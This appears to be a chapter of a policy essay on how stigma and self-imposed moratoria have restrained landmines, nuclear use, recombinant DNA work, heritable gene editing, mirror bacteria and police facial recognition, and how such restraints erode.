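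Governments restricted trade in antipersonnel mines before they agreed to ban them. In October 1992, at the urging of Senator Patrick Leahy, Congress passed a law suspending American exports. The law required nothing of other countries, but other exporters declared their own moratoria over the next few years. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a ban. This took the negotiations out of the United Nations disarmament conference, where any member could block a text. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty (Finnemore and Sikkink count 124).

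The Mine Ban Treaty forbids the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances". Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten. The treaty has no standing inspectorate, so the campaign set up its own network of researchers, who have published a report on every country's conduct each year since 1999. The researchers have no right to enter any country, but laid mines are hard to hide because they injure people.

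Few security campaigns have gone as well as the one against landmines. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, compares several, including those against nuclear weapons, and concludes that to succeed, campaigners need governments that are uncertain about policy, an issue they can reframe, plenty of resources, and strategic partners. The landmine campaign had all four. The end of the Cold War had left many armies unsure what they needed mines for, and campaigners could present landmines as a medical problem rather than an arms control one.

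### Behaviour outside the treaty

Stigma should also affect countries that never joined the treaty and so are not bound by it. By 2025 there was a good deal of evidence that it had.

According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, more than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and as many as 40 had stopped. Four of those 40 were outside the treaty: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. The campaign still listed 12 other countries outside the treaty as producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively producing or developing mines. The other eight were listed because they had declined to rule out future production. Singapore, for example, was still on the list ten years after its only known manufacturer said it had stopped making the mines.

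Open trade in landmines nearly disappeared. Earlier editions of the Monitor describe a de facto global ban on transfers from the mid-1990s, and the 2025 edition treats an Iranian advertisement for mines as news. Use by governments also became rare, though it never stopped. Between mid-2024 and October 2025, the campaign reported new use by four of the 31 countries outside the treaty: Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the reports began. Rebel groups cannot join a treaty, but some also gave up mines, and at least 70 have promised to do so since 1997.

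The figures for stockpiles are weaker evidence. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, but the treaty required them to. Earlier editions of the Monitor put non-members' stocks at about 160 million in 1999 and under 50 million by the mid-2010s, but most of that drop came from a correction after China said it held fewer than five million mines, not the 110 million researchers had assumed. A United Nations human rights report that YubaNet covered in 2026 says only that states still hold millions.

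The rest has other possible explanations besides stigma. Once some three dozen former producers had joined the treaty, an exporter had few respectable customers left, so trade would have shrunk even without stigma. Many countries outside the treaty also fought no war in which they would have wanted mines. Mines may also have become less useful. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that they do little against mechanised infantry, that other weapons achieve the same effect, and that somebody has to watch a minefield day and night.

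The American case is harder to explain without stigma, because the armed forces wanted to keep their mines. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that it would follow almost all of the treaty's rules without joining. Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* attributes this to *rhetorical entrapment*, in which critics exploit the gap between what a government says and what it does. Over about 25 years, campaigners and sympathetic politicians repeatedly drew officials into arguments about harm to civilians. Each administration tried to quiet the critics with a partial concession, and the concessions accumulated.

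They were also easy to undo. The campaign took the United States off its list of producers in 2014, put it back in 2020 after Donald Trump relaxed the policy, and removed it again in 2022 when Joe Biden restored most of the limits. If the norm had become a taboo in Washington, a new president would not have considered relaxing the policy.

### The withdrawals

Biden's policy of June 2022 ruled out transfers of antipersonnel mines. In November 2024 his administration announced a shipment of them to Ukraine, and in December it announced another. Ukraine was a party to the treaty, so it had promised never to acquire them.

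In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty because of the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus. Finland followed in April. All five had left by 20 February 2026, the first countries to do so. In July 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty until its war with Russia ended. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a member cannot complete a withdrawal while at war. Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) therefore urged other members to publicly reject such attempts.

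The five countries do not seem to have withdrawn because they discovered they needed mines. Latvia's army concluded in January 2024 that the country should stay in the treaty, and the commander of Estonia's forces told a parliamentary committee the same in December 2024, three months before the joint statement. In 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces said they did not see antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. Finland's prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat when he announced the withdrawal.

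Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a Polish member of parliament, made a military case for withdrawal. She said that Ukraine had laid almost three million antipersonnel mines on its border at the start of the invasion and had slowed the Russian columns, according to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*. Laying that many mines would have been a massive breach of the treaty. Her figure is hard to reconcile with the campaign's 2025 report, which finds growing signs that Ukraine used mines in 2024 and 2025, though on an unclear scale. Tamar Gabelnick, the campaign's director, thinks the governments wanted to show their voters that they were doing something, and asks how a mine protects anyone from a drone, as The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* reported. Gabelnick has an obvious interest in that explanation, but the armies' earlier assessments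 support it.

By November 2026 the treaty had 162 members, down from 166, because the five had left and Lebanon had joined. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), the campaign's count of countries that make mines or keep the option of making them had risen from 12 to 15, and Poland was now an active producer. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers and has talked of exporting some to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The purchase would equal more than a quarter of the mines that all the treaty's members have destroyed since 1999. Ukraine was making mines on 3D printers and dropping them from drones.

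The United States had reversed its earlier limits on landmines by then, and Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* reported that the country may have scattered mines from the air over Iran in March 2026. The mines in the photographs appear to be anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not cover, but the system that scatters them can also scatter anti-personnel mines.

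Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The withdrawals did not cause this, since none took effect until the last week of the year. Half the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which had never joined the treaty.

### What a rising threat does to stigma

Stigma acts as a penalty, so one would expect a state to accept it when the forbidden weapon becomes valuable enough. In the game with two rivals, a penalty of a tenth of the prize changed the conduct of players who were already close to indifferent, and a government that fears invasion is not close to indifferent. But fear doesn't fully explain why some states left the mine ban treaty, because Norway also borders Russia and belongs to the same alliance, yet it stayed in. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, told Reuters in April 2025 that weakening the commitment would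 reduce the stigma and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines.

The disapproval a state faces for leaving the treaty also seems to have weakened. Most of the governments whose opinion matters to a Baltic state are allies that share its fear of Russia. Four ministers announced their recommendation jointly, which spread any criticism among them. At least 22 members of the treaty expressed concern, as did the group of African states, but the campaign called the overall reaction "relatively muted". In 2025 all 27 members of the European Union belonged to the treaty. A year later five did not, and a sixth government that wanted to leave would attract much less attention than the first.

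When these countries left the treaty, they gave notice, waited the required six months and explained themselves, which by Finnemore and Sikkink's test is evidence that they still felt the norm's pull. Russia, which never joined, has laid mines across Ukraine on a huge scale without doing any of this. Colonel Riku Mikkonen of the Finnish army promised that it would record where it lays mines, remove them after a conflict and train with dummies, according to Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million*. Campaigners rejected such rules of responsible use in the 1990s, and they are easier to bend than the taboo Finland has given up.

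### Why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945

*The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, makes the best-known case that a taboo has restrained a powerful state. It compares the American decision to bomb Japan in 1945 with the decisions not to use nuclear weapons in the Korean, Vietnam and Persian Gulf wars. Deterrence, or fear of retaliation, is the standard explanation for restraint between nuclear powers. Tannenwald pointed out that it cannot easily explain why the United States held back when it had a nuclear monopoly, until 1949, or when it fought enemies who had no nuclear weapons.

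She argues that the taboo worked partly by making the bomb politically harder to use, because its use would anger allies and voters. When Harry Truman told reporters in November 1950 that its use in Korea was under active consideration, the British prime minister flew to Washington within days. She also argues that the taboo changed how officials classified the weapon. In 1945 they treated it as a bigger bomb, but by 1991 most put it in a category of its own and thought using it was incompatible with the kind of country they believed the United States was.

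Some of the best evidence that stigma constrained the use of nuclear weapons comes from officials who resented it. The minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953 record President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreeing that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. They would hardly have discussed this if they had not felt constrained. But Eisenhower was still weighing the use of these weapons, so the constraint was not yet a taboo in the strict sense.

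Deterrence explains more of these cases than it first appears to. Truman had about 300 bombs in 1950 and wanted to keep them for a war with the Soviet Union, which had tested its own bomb in 1949 and was allied to China and North Korea. North Vietnam also had nuclear-armed backers.

The stronger rival explanation is that nuclear weapons have limited military use. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, a study four physicists wrote for the Pentagon in 1967, concluded that such weapons would do little against troops scattered in forest, and that American bases would make much better targets if the enemy acquired some. Colin Powell, the senior American officer during the Gulf War, recalled in his memoirs that he had a nuclear option studied at the request of the defence secretary, Dick Cheney. The study found that seriously damaging a single armoured division spread across the desert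 would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Powell showed Cheney the result and then had the study destroyed. The finding supports the utility explanation, but destroying the study suggests that Powell was also embarrassed to have it.

T.V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), takes a position between these. He describes a tradition that leaders keep to protect their reputations and to avoid setting a precedent for others. Such a tradition is weaker than a taboo, because leaders who respect it still calculate whether breaking it would serve their interests.

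It is hard to distinguish these explanations using history, because they all predict the same thing in most cases. The decisive test would be a war in which a nuclear weapon was clearly the best tool and neither the enemy nor its allies could retaliate, but there have been few such wars, if any.

### Asking the public

Experiments can present the missing case as a hypothetical. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave a representative sample of roughly 750 American adults an invented news story. In it, al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a remote laboratory in Syria, and the president was choosing between a conventional and a nuclear strike. Both strikes would kill the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of destroying the target. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent a version in which the conventional strike had a 90%,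 70% or 45% chance.

When the two strikes were equally likely to work, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, just over half did. Even more said they would approve of a nuclear strike that the president had already carried out. Those who preferred conventional weapons did so mainly because they feared setting a precedent that could lead others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Press and colleagues concluded that the public's aversion to using nuclear weapons is weak and has little in common with a taboo.

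These results could still reflect some aversion to nuclear weapons. When both strikes had equal odds of success and would kill equal numbers, people with no aversion would have split about evenly, but only 19% chose the nuclear strike. Even in the condition most favourable to nuclear use, nearly half declined to double the chance of stopping a terrorist bomb. But a taboo as strict as the one Tannenwald describes should have kept support for the nuclear strike low in every condition, and support rose well above 19% in some.

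In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which the United States could either invade Iran and lose 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56% preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% did when it would kill two million. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found that many people in all four countries would accept nuclear use when it offered a military advantage.

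Later work disputes what the answers mean. *Still Taboo?* (Koch and Wells, 2021) found that support fell when respondents read a vivid account of what a nuclear explosion does to people. The 2013 story had removed much of what makes the weapon repellent by making the two strikes equally deadly. *Greater Goods* (Rathbun and Stein, 2020) argues that many supporters of a strike have moral reasons, such as retribution and loyalty to their own side. If so, these people follow a different morality from the one the taboo expresses, and campaigners would be wrong to treat them as amoral.

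A more basic objection is that the public does not launch nuclear weapons. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) examines records of American war games from 1958 to 1972, in which officials and officers played out crises. The players were mostly very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. War games are hypothetical too, but these players knew the plans and had some idea of what would follow a nuclear strike.

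### Three routes

Stigma can stop a government in three ways. Its leaders may believe that the act is wrong. They may not believe this but fear what allies, voters or enemies will do. Or planners may have stopped considering the option, so nobody presents it to the leaders.

Inner conviction is the only one of these that works in secret, because it needs no audience. But it depends on who is in office, as American landmine policy has shown three times since 2014. The survey experiments measure little besides conviction, because respondents who choose a nuclear strike do not have to face angry allies afterwards. The results show that the American public's conviction is weak, but they do not measure how much a president would fear the reaction abroad.

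Fear of how others will react can restrain even those who do not believe in a norm, and it explains why the officials Bower describes kept reluctantly making concessions. This fear works only if others can see the act and would punish it. Neither condition held for Soviet biologists in the 1970s. The Baltic governments acted openly, but their allies were not inclined to punish them. This route to restraint is therefore the most vulnerable to a rising threat, which makes the weapon more attractive and other states more forgiving.

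Removal from planning often begins with one of the other two, but it can outlast both. An army that has destroyed its mines, stopped training with them and bought other weapons can do without mines even if it feels no shame about them. Nuclear weapons have mostly stayed in military planning. The states that own them keep them ready and rehearse their use, so restraint in a crisis depends on what leaders believe and fear at the time. The partial exception is the battlefield nuclear weapons that the United States withdrew from its army after 1991, which left ground commanders without nuclear shells they could request.

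In Finland, this kind of restraint has outlasted the others. Finland joined the treaty in 2012 and destroyed its stocks. Its withdrawal took effect in January 2026, but the army still had to choose among about six Finnish companies that might be able to make the mines. Many of the foreign partners that might otherwise have supplied them are still bound by the treaty. Finland expects to sign contracts by the end of 2027 and begin production in 2028.

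## Recombinant DNA, gene-edited babies and mirror bacteria: moratoria called by scientists

Governments made the decisions about mines and biological weapons, but in biology, researchers have several times asked one another to stop experiments that were legal, that funders would have paid for, and that might have greatly advanced someone's career.

### The halt of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make *recombinant DNA* by cutting DNA out of one organism and splicing it into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Others soon made splicing much easier. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how an experiment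 by Berg's student John Morrow both attracted entrepreneurs and alarmed scientists who feared that dangerous genes would leave the laboratory.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked for caution, but not a halt, with other animal DNA. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were judging a potential risk with very little data.

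The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, about 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists attended for four days. The participants had to decide whether to lift the halt, and on what conditions. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the halt lifted. Most of the others agreed that work should resume under strict rules that matched each experiment to a level of containment. Containment could be physical, ranging from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms, or biological, using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants still wanted a few experiments to wait. An NIH committee turned their recommendations into guidelines, which the agency issued in July 1976.

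### Why the halt held

As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the halt. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people who ran them mostly knew one another. A scientist who cheated would also have gained little, because scientists get credit by publishing, and a paper would have revealed the breach.

Governments paid for nearly all the work. Britain's Medical Research Council told its scientists to comply, and American researchers knew the NIH would decide on their next grant. The 1976 guidelines also relied on funding, since they were a condition of NIH money and did not bind anyone who did not take it.

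The halt was also short, and researchers gave up much less than the word "moratorium" suggests. After seven months, the Asilomar conference replaced it with rules that allowed most of the work. Researchers were delayed but did not have to abandon the field, and their rivals were delayed just as long.

Very little of this became law. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months starting in 1976, and passed an ordinance that bound everyone in the city. Congress considered more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 and passed none, after scientists lobbied against them. The NIH began to relax its guidelines soon afterwards because nobody had been harmed.

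Critics, including the historian of science Susan Wright in *Molecular Politics* (1994), think the organisers defined the problem narrowly to keep control of it. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, and asked only how to keep bacteria inside a laboratory, a question on which biologists were the obvious experts. The later lobbying fits Wright's account. In the organisers' defence, 150 people could settle a narrow question in four days, and they would probably have settled nothing about weapons. But the Soviet Union, which sent biologists to Asilomar, was setting up Biopreparat at about that time, and Biopreparat later used the new methods on weapons. The genetic alteration of human beings became an issue again forty years later.

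### The first gene-edited babies

*Heritable* or *germline* editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an embryo, so that any child born from it passes the change on. CRISPR, a tool developed in 2012, made such editing cheap enough to be a practical possibility. In 2015 Berg and David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, joined a public appeal to discourage heritable editing. That December an international summit in Washington declared that laboratory research could continue, but that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate.

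These statements set conditions but did not say who would judge when they had been met. A 2017 report from the American National Academies went a little further, saying that trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict criteria. He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, cited the report to support his project.

In November 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, who had since been born, to make them resistant to HIV. Condemnation came quickly. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, 122 Chinese scientists renounced the experiments, and a vice-minister said the work had blatantly violated Chinese regulations. Baltimore, who chaired a second summit in Hong Kong that week, called the affair "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community".

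Several American scientists knew beforehand of He Jiankui's plan to create gene-edited babies. Some told him they disapproved, but none raised a public alarm. A norm that relies on disapproval needs someone to object publicly before the act, and these scientists had no obvious person to tell.

The Library of Congress (2018) found that China's 2003 ethics guidelines prohibited making babies from edited embryos but contained no penalties. Separate rules on fertility treatment allowed medical institutions to be fined up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,300). In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen nevertheless sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. A group of Chinese bioethicists observed in *Chinese Bioethicists* (Center for Genetics and Society) that the ethical offences the court listed broke administrative rules but no criminal or civil law. They thought the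 court might have been trying to fill this gap in the law, and praised it for that.

### What the breach did to the norm

In March 2019 Berg and 17 others, from seven countries, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on the clinical use of heritable gene editing. Governments would voluntarily allow no such use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and justified its decision. The group did not want a treaty or a permanent ban. Baltimore still thought the proposal too rigid, and governments never adopted it as a common policy.

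China went further than the group had asked. Its Civil Code of May 2020 tightened the rules on gene editing, China Daily reported. According to Sixth Tone's *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?*, China's criminal law outlawed implanting edited human embryos from 1 March 2021, with a maximum sentence of seven years. A July 2024 guideline called any clinical research on germline editing "irresponsible and not allowed", as quoted in Caixin Global's *China Explicitly Bans Editing DNA of Human Reproductive Cells* (2024). Joy Zhang's *China's ethics guidelines* (2024) counts that as at least the fourth national version of the ban. The breach therefore led China to criminalise a practice that only guidelines had barred for fifteen years.

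Since late 2015, the US Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration to consider any trial that would start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. The ban is part of a spending law, so Congress has to renew it every year.

For some years the scandal seemed to have put people off editing embryos for pregnancy, but investors then began to back it. By 2025 three startups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, had shown an interest, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. Preventive has raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, according to Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian summary of other outlets' reports. Preventive's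 founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company is doing only preclinical research and has no current plan to implant an embryo.

The technology has improved too. In June 2026, researchers reported using a newer technique to edit human embryos at the single-cell stage. Tangermann (2026) described other scientists' alarm in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*.

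Tie told NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) that safety must come first, and that if someone can prove the technology safe, not pursuing it would be unethical. Origin tests its gene editors on cells from donated embryos, and she hopes the data will persuade Congress to lift its ban. She is offering to meet the scientists' own condition, "not until it is safe". Any moratorium that rests on safety alone has this weakness, because a company can set out to meet its condition. The Washington summit also required broad agreement in society, which a company cannot achieve by running an experiment, but Tie's case relies on safety.

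Neither company has openly broken the norm. Both explain themselves at length, which suggests, by Finnemore and Sikkink's test, that the norm still exists. It is no longer a taboo among the people who fund and run the companies, if it ever was. Scientists still criticize them publicly. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, told NPR that Origin was giving people false hope and might set the field back by rushing. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, doubts that the companies are honest about their motives. But a privately funded startup does not need either man's approval for a grant. In May 2025 two scientific societies and a trade body for gene and cell therapy companies called for a ten-year moratorium. Companies that treat patients with gene editing have good reason to want one, since a baby harmed by editing could discredit them too.

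### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things use only one form of each. Proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and some are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A *mirror bacterium*, which nobody has made, would consist entirely of opposite forms.

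In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, they feared that immune systems and natural predators would fail to recognise such a bacterium, so that it could spread if it escaped. They published a 299-page technical report with the warning, and estimated that creating one was at least a decade away. They did not object to mirror molecules.

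Several of the 38 signatories had hoped to create a mirror organism in the long term until their own analysis changed their minds. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had received American public money to work towards a mirror cell. She gave up the project, a sacrifice that signatories with no such plans could not make.

Scientists give up little by not making mirror bacteria, however. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in October 2025 that the bacteria appear to have no substantial benefits, and that scientists in China, the United States and Europe agreed they should not exist. In June 2026 two microbiologists, Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, reached the same conclusion by asking whether the work would solve an important problem and whether anyone could minimise its risks. They are unlikely allies. In *More tedium to call out*, Wain-Hobson complains that both have fiercely supported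 experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

Some scientists question parts of the warning. One told the American Association of Immunologists, whose members helped write the report, that it said too little about how the immune system might respond and which drugs might work (AAI, 2025). Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, says that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. He and others think a broad moratorium on early research would be premature, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (*MIT Technology Review*, April 2026). The dispute is mostly about which research to restrict. A ban on making mirror bacteria would be clear, but the steps towards making them overlap with useful chemistry, and RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* finds no established way to decide which steps to restrict.

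It is harder to show that funders have held back. The December 2024 group asked them not to pay for such work, and no funder seems to have announced that it would, but few seem to have put a refusal in writing. In 2026 the RAND Forecasting Initiative was still asking forecasters, in *Will any major international non-governmental research funders implement specific policies*, whether even one large private funder would do so by the end of 2030. Some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell, according to a RAND report summarized in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. RAND urges Washington to work with China in particular, because a single success anywhere might be impossible to contain.

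The first formal rule came on 20 July 2026, 19 months after the warning. The United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful, and a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the definition. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science money for up to five years. The policy only strongly encourages institutions that receive no federal money to follow it, and according to another footnote, stopping all American entities would take a statute. The 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA also relied on federal funding and did not bind institutions without it. Huxiu, a Chinese news site, reported in September 2026 that no government had yet passed a law against mirror-life research.

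The footnote also stems partly from an earlier moratorium. In 2012 influenza researchers paused their own work on making bird flu spread more easily between mammals, and the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* traces later American policies on dangerous pathogens to that pause. Officials made a rule for mirror bacteria quickly partly because they could add it to an existing one.

### When the researchers work for competitors

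Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts Asilomar with the 2026 calls for AI companies to slow down, and argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. The years just after Asilomar only partly support this argument.

In 1977 and 1978 three teams raced to make insulin in bacteria. One, at the University of California, San Francisco, breached the NIH guidelines by using a piece of bacterial DNA before the agency had certified it as safe. A Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory because the guidelines required extreme containment for human genes. The third team was at Genentech, which Herbert Boyer, another signatory of the 1974 letter, had co-founded in 1976. Genentech followed the guidelines but avoided most of the delay by building its insulin gene from chemicals, because the strictest rules covered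 genes from human tissue. It won the race. Only two years after Asilomar, competition for a valuable product had strained the guidelines in both academia and industry.

At a company, managers rather than researchers decide whether to halt a project. Berg could postpone his experiment because it was his. An engineer at an AI company can refuse to work on a training run, but the managers can assign someone else, and they answer to investors who paid for the model. No public agency funds all the AI companies as the NIH funded nearly every American laboratory. Homeland Security Newswire points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were also competing for market position ahead of share listings that could each raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. They would lose far more from a seven-month pause than Berg did.

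Companies can also keep their work secret more easily than academics can. An academic who breaks a moratorium has to reveal it to get any credit, and even He Jiankui, who had hidden his work for well over a year, released videos about it. A company can earn money from a model without publishing its training methods. AI researchers have still tried to uphold norms of their own, including one about how to train models that reason in writing, and some companies paused work in 2026. But a researcher who objects usually needs either an employer who agrees or enough colleagues who will also refuse.

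## Facial recognition and sexual deepfakes: AI uses that lost respectability

In June 2020 three large employers, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, agreed with the objectors. Within four days of one another, they stopped or limited sales of facial recognition to the police, though no law required it. By early 2026, using AI to make fake nude pictures of real people had become far more disreputable than facial recognition ever was, and the European Union has since banned the tools for it.

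### Three pledges in four days

Facial recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and searches a database for similar lists. Police mostly use it to identify people recorded by security cameras.

Research on accuracy began to damage the technology's reputation in 2018. In *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, made by IBM, Microsoft and a Chinese company. IBM's program misclassified 35% of darker-skinned women and under 1% of lighter-skinned men. The next year, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji found a similar gap in Amazon's Rekognition.

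Amazon disputed the research, arguing in part that guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching two faces. The objection is fair, but the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had tested matching in 2018, and Rekognition wrongly paired 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold too low. A federal study in 2019 supported Buolamwini and Raji's conclusions, according to Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*.

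Amazon kept selling the software to police through two years of criticism. The ACLU (2020) dates its campaign from 2018, when it revealed the sales. At the company's annual meeting in May 2019, under 3% of the shareholders' votes backed a proposal to stop them. On 25 May 2020, a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and protests against racism in policing spread across the country. Pisani (2020) noted in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* that Amazon did not say why it acted when it did. The protests are the obvious explanation for the timing, since the research was no longer new.

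IBM moved first, on 8 June. Its chief executive told Congress that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software", according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Peters (2020) reported in *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology* that the company would also stop developing and researching the technology.

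Two days later Amazon declared a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, but let organisations looking for trafficking victims and missing children keep using it. Amazon said in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it hoped a year would give Congress time to write rules. On 11 June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition technology to American police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights".

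Smith said Microsoft had no American police customers to lose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Amazon had some, but one of the best known, a sheriff's office in Oregon, was paying about $7 a month, The Washington Post reported in 2019. Campaigners called Amazon's pause a "public relations stunt", according to Thorbecke's *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* (2020). Amazon at least reversed a position it had publicly defended for two years. But so little revenue was at stake that the pledges, like the anti-satellite one, are little evidence of whether these companies would have given up a business they needed.

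### What the companies did next

In 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office for a system that includes facial matching for the police. Few people who read the headlines about IBM's 2020 pledge would have expected it to allow this. But its wording covered "general purpose" facial recognition, and IBM said the contract was consistent with the pledge because the system was not general purpose and would not support mass surveillance.

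Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in May 2021, according to the ACLU of Washington (2021). In January 2024, a Justice Department list of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting one with Rekognition. Amazon denied having relaxed the moratorium. It said the moratorium covered only police comparing faces in criminal investigations, and that Rekognition has many other uses. Microsoft broadened its restrictions in 2024, barring American police departments from doing facial recognition with the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud service.

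Congress never passed the law that Microsoft set as its condition for resuming sales. Microsoft cannot meet that condition on its own, whereas gene-editing startups can try to meet a safety condition through their own experiments.

### The suppliers that made no pledge

Smith acknowledged that the pledges would be less effective if other companies did not make similar ones, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police, echoing Amazon, and IBM* (2020). Most of the specialist companies that already supplied the police made no such pledge. Two weeks later The New York Times reported that Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 after software matched his face to a shoplifter's. The algorithms came from NEC and Rank One Computing, so the police could still have arrested him even if IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had made their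 pledges a year earlier.

Clearview AI, a New York startup, had copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites without asking anyone. Its software lets a police officer upload a picture of a stranger and get back other pictures of that person, with links to where those pictures appeared. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, responded to the pledges by saying his company still believed in the technology the others were abandoning. Clearview claimed about 600 law enforcement agencies as users in early 2020 and 3,100 in 2021, though many of them may only have tried it.

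The pledges probably did little to cause that growth. Clearview was expanding before June 2020, and the three companies had few police customers for it to take over. But its success shows how stigma can change who supplies a technology without reducing the supply. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft sell to almost everyone and recruit from universities where many students disliked the police contracts. Clearview sold mainly to the police, who did not disapprove of the technology.

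Axon, the largest American seller of police body cameras, complicates this explanation. It came out against facial recognition in 2019, according to Government Technology's *Microsoft Joins Rising Chorus Against Facial Recognition*, although its customers were the police. But in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that recognise faces.

### Facial recognition law, and its reversals

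San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, a year before the pledges. Boston, Portland and more than a dozen other cities followed, and Vermont, Virginia and Maine passed statewide limits. In Congress, the police reform bill of 2020 would have limited federal use of facial recognition and banned its use with police body cameras, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use*. The House passed the bill, but the Senate did not.

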